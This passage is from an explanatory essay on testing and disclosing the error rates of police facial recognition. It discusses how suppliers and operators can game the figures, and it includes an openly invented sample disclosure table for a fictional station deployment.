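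Suppliers can also game a test by submitting a specially tuned version of their software or by training it on test images that have been in use for years. Testers have already used the 2022 street footage on at least two suppliers' products. The tester should therefore keep the images secret, replace some of them regularly, and take the software from a working police system rather than from the supplier.

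Operators can also manipulate the figures. If a contract penalizes only false alerts, the operator can raise the threshold and miss more people. If "unconfirmed" alerts count as correct, officers have a reason to leave doubtful ones unconfirmed. Publishing the false-alert rate, the miss rate and a separate count of unresolved alerts makes both practices visible.

Courts mostly examine past events, so an error rate is still useful after a software update, even though it no longer reliably predicts how the system will perform. A defendant arrested in March 2025 needs the error rate of the version that ran then, even if the police have since replaced it. The operator should therefore keep a working copy of each version and rerun a standard set of test images whenever the software or threshold changes. The rerun needs computer time but no new volunteers. It won't detect changes in the crowd or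 the watchlist, so the operator still needs the logs.

Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing. A report that includes all the counts should hold up better than one that gives only a single rate, because a later court can recalculate the rates from the counts.

### A model disclosure

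The force, the software and every number below are invented. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | GateMatch at Northmere Central station |
| --- | --- |
| Use | Northmere Police compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. An operator checks each alert before officers approach anyone. |
| Version and threshold | GateMatch 4.2.1 at 0.62, from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. A score of 0.62 doesn't mean a 62% chance of a correct match. |
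| List | 8,000 people on average. Staff checked 300 entries at random and found six people who were no longer wanted, or 2% (1% to 4%). |
| Missed people | 600 volunteers on a test list each walked past once. The software missed 72, or 12% (10% to 15%). |
| False alerts in the test | None among the same 600 volunteers, searched against 160,000 photographs of other people. The true rate for a list that long could be as high as 0.5%. |
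| Alerts in use | 130 alerts from 1.5 million faces scanned: 90 confirmed correct, 30 false, and 10 where the person left before officers could check. |
| False positive rate in use | 1 in 50,000 faces, or 1 in 37,500 if the 10 unresolved alerts were all false. |
| Base rate | About 1 face in 14,000 belonged to someone on the list, estimated from the correct alerts and the 12% miss rate. |
| Precision | 69% to 77% of alerts were correct, depending on the unresolved ones. At a station with a tenth as many listed people, it would be roughly 20%. |
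| Missed people by group | White 20 of 200 (7% to 15%), Asian 24 of 200 (8% to 17%), Black 28 of 200 (10% to 19%). The test can't show whether these rates really differ. |
| False alerts by group | None at 0.62, so each group's rate against the 160,000 photographs could be up to 1.5%. At 0.54, the volunteers who set off false alerts were White 4 of 200 (1% to 5%), Asian 7 of 200 (2% to 7%) and Black 13 of 200 (4% to 11%). False alerts at 0.62 may also fall more often on Black passers-by. |
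| Operators | In a test with planted pairs, operators accepted 24 of 200 lookalikes (8% to 17%) and rejected 10 of 200 genuine matches (3% to 9%). In use, they let through 12 of the 30 false alerts, so the planted pairs were probably too easy. |
| Stops | Officers stopped 102 people, 12 of them wrongly. |
| Test conditions | Two weekdays in May 2025, at the station, in daylight. The force also uses the system at night, when it probably misses more people. Nobody has tested that. |
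| Tester and funding | A university laboratory ran the test and chose the photographs. Northmere Police paid. The supplier installed the software but didn't see the photographs or edit the results. This was the only test of version 4.2.1. |
| Records | Hours, settings, list size, faces scanned, number of faces at each score, and the outcome of every alert. The system deletes unmatched faces at once, and alert pictures after 31 days unless a case depends on them. |
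| Known gaps | Close relatives of listed people face a higher risk of a false alert than these figures suggest. Operators may have rejected a few correct alerts, which this table counts as false. |
| Next test | Before any change of version or threshold, and by May 2027 at the latest. |
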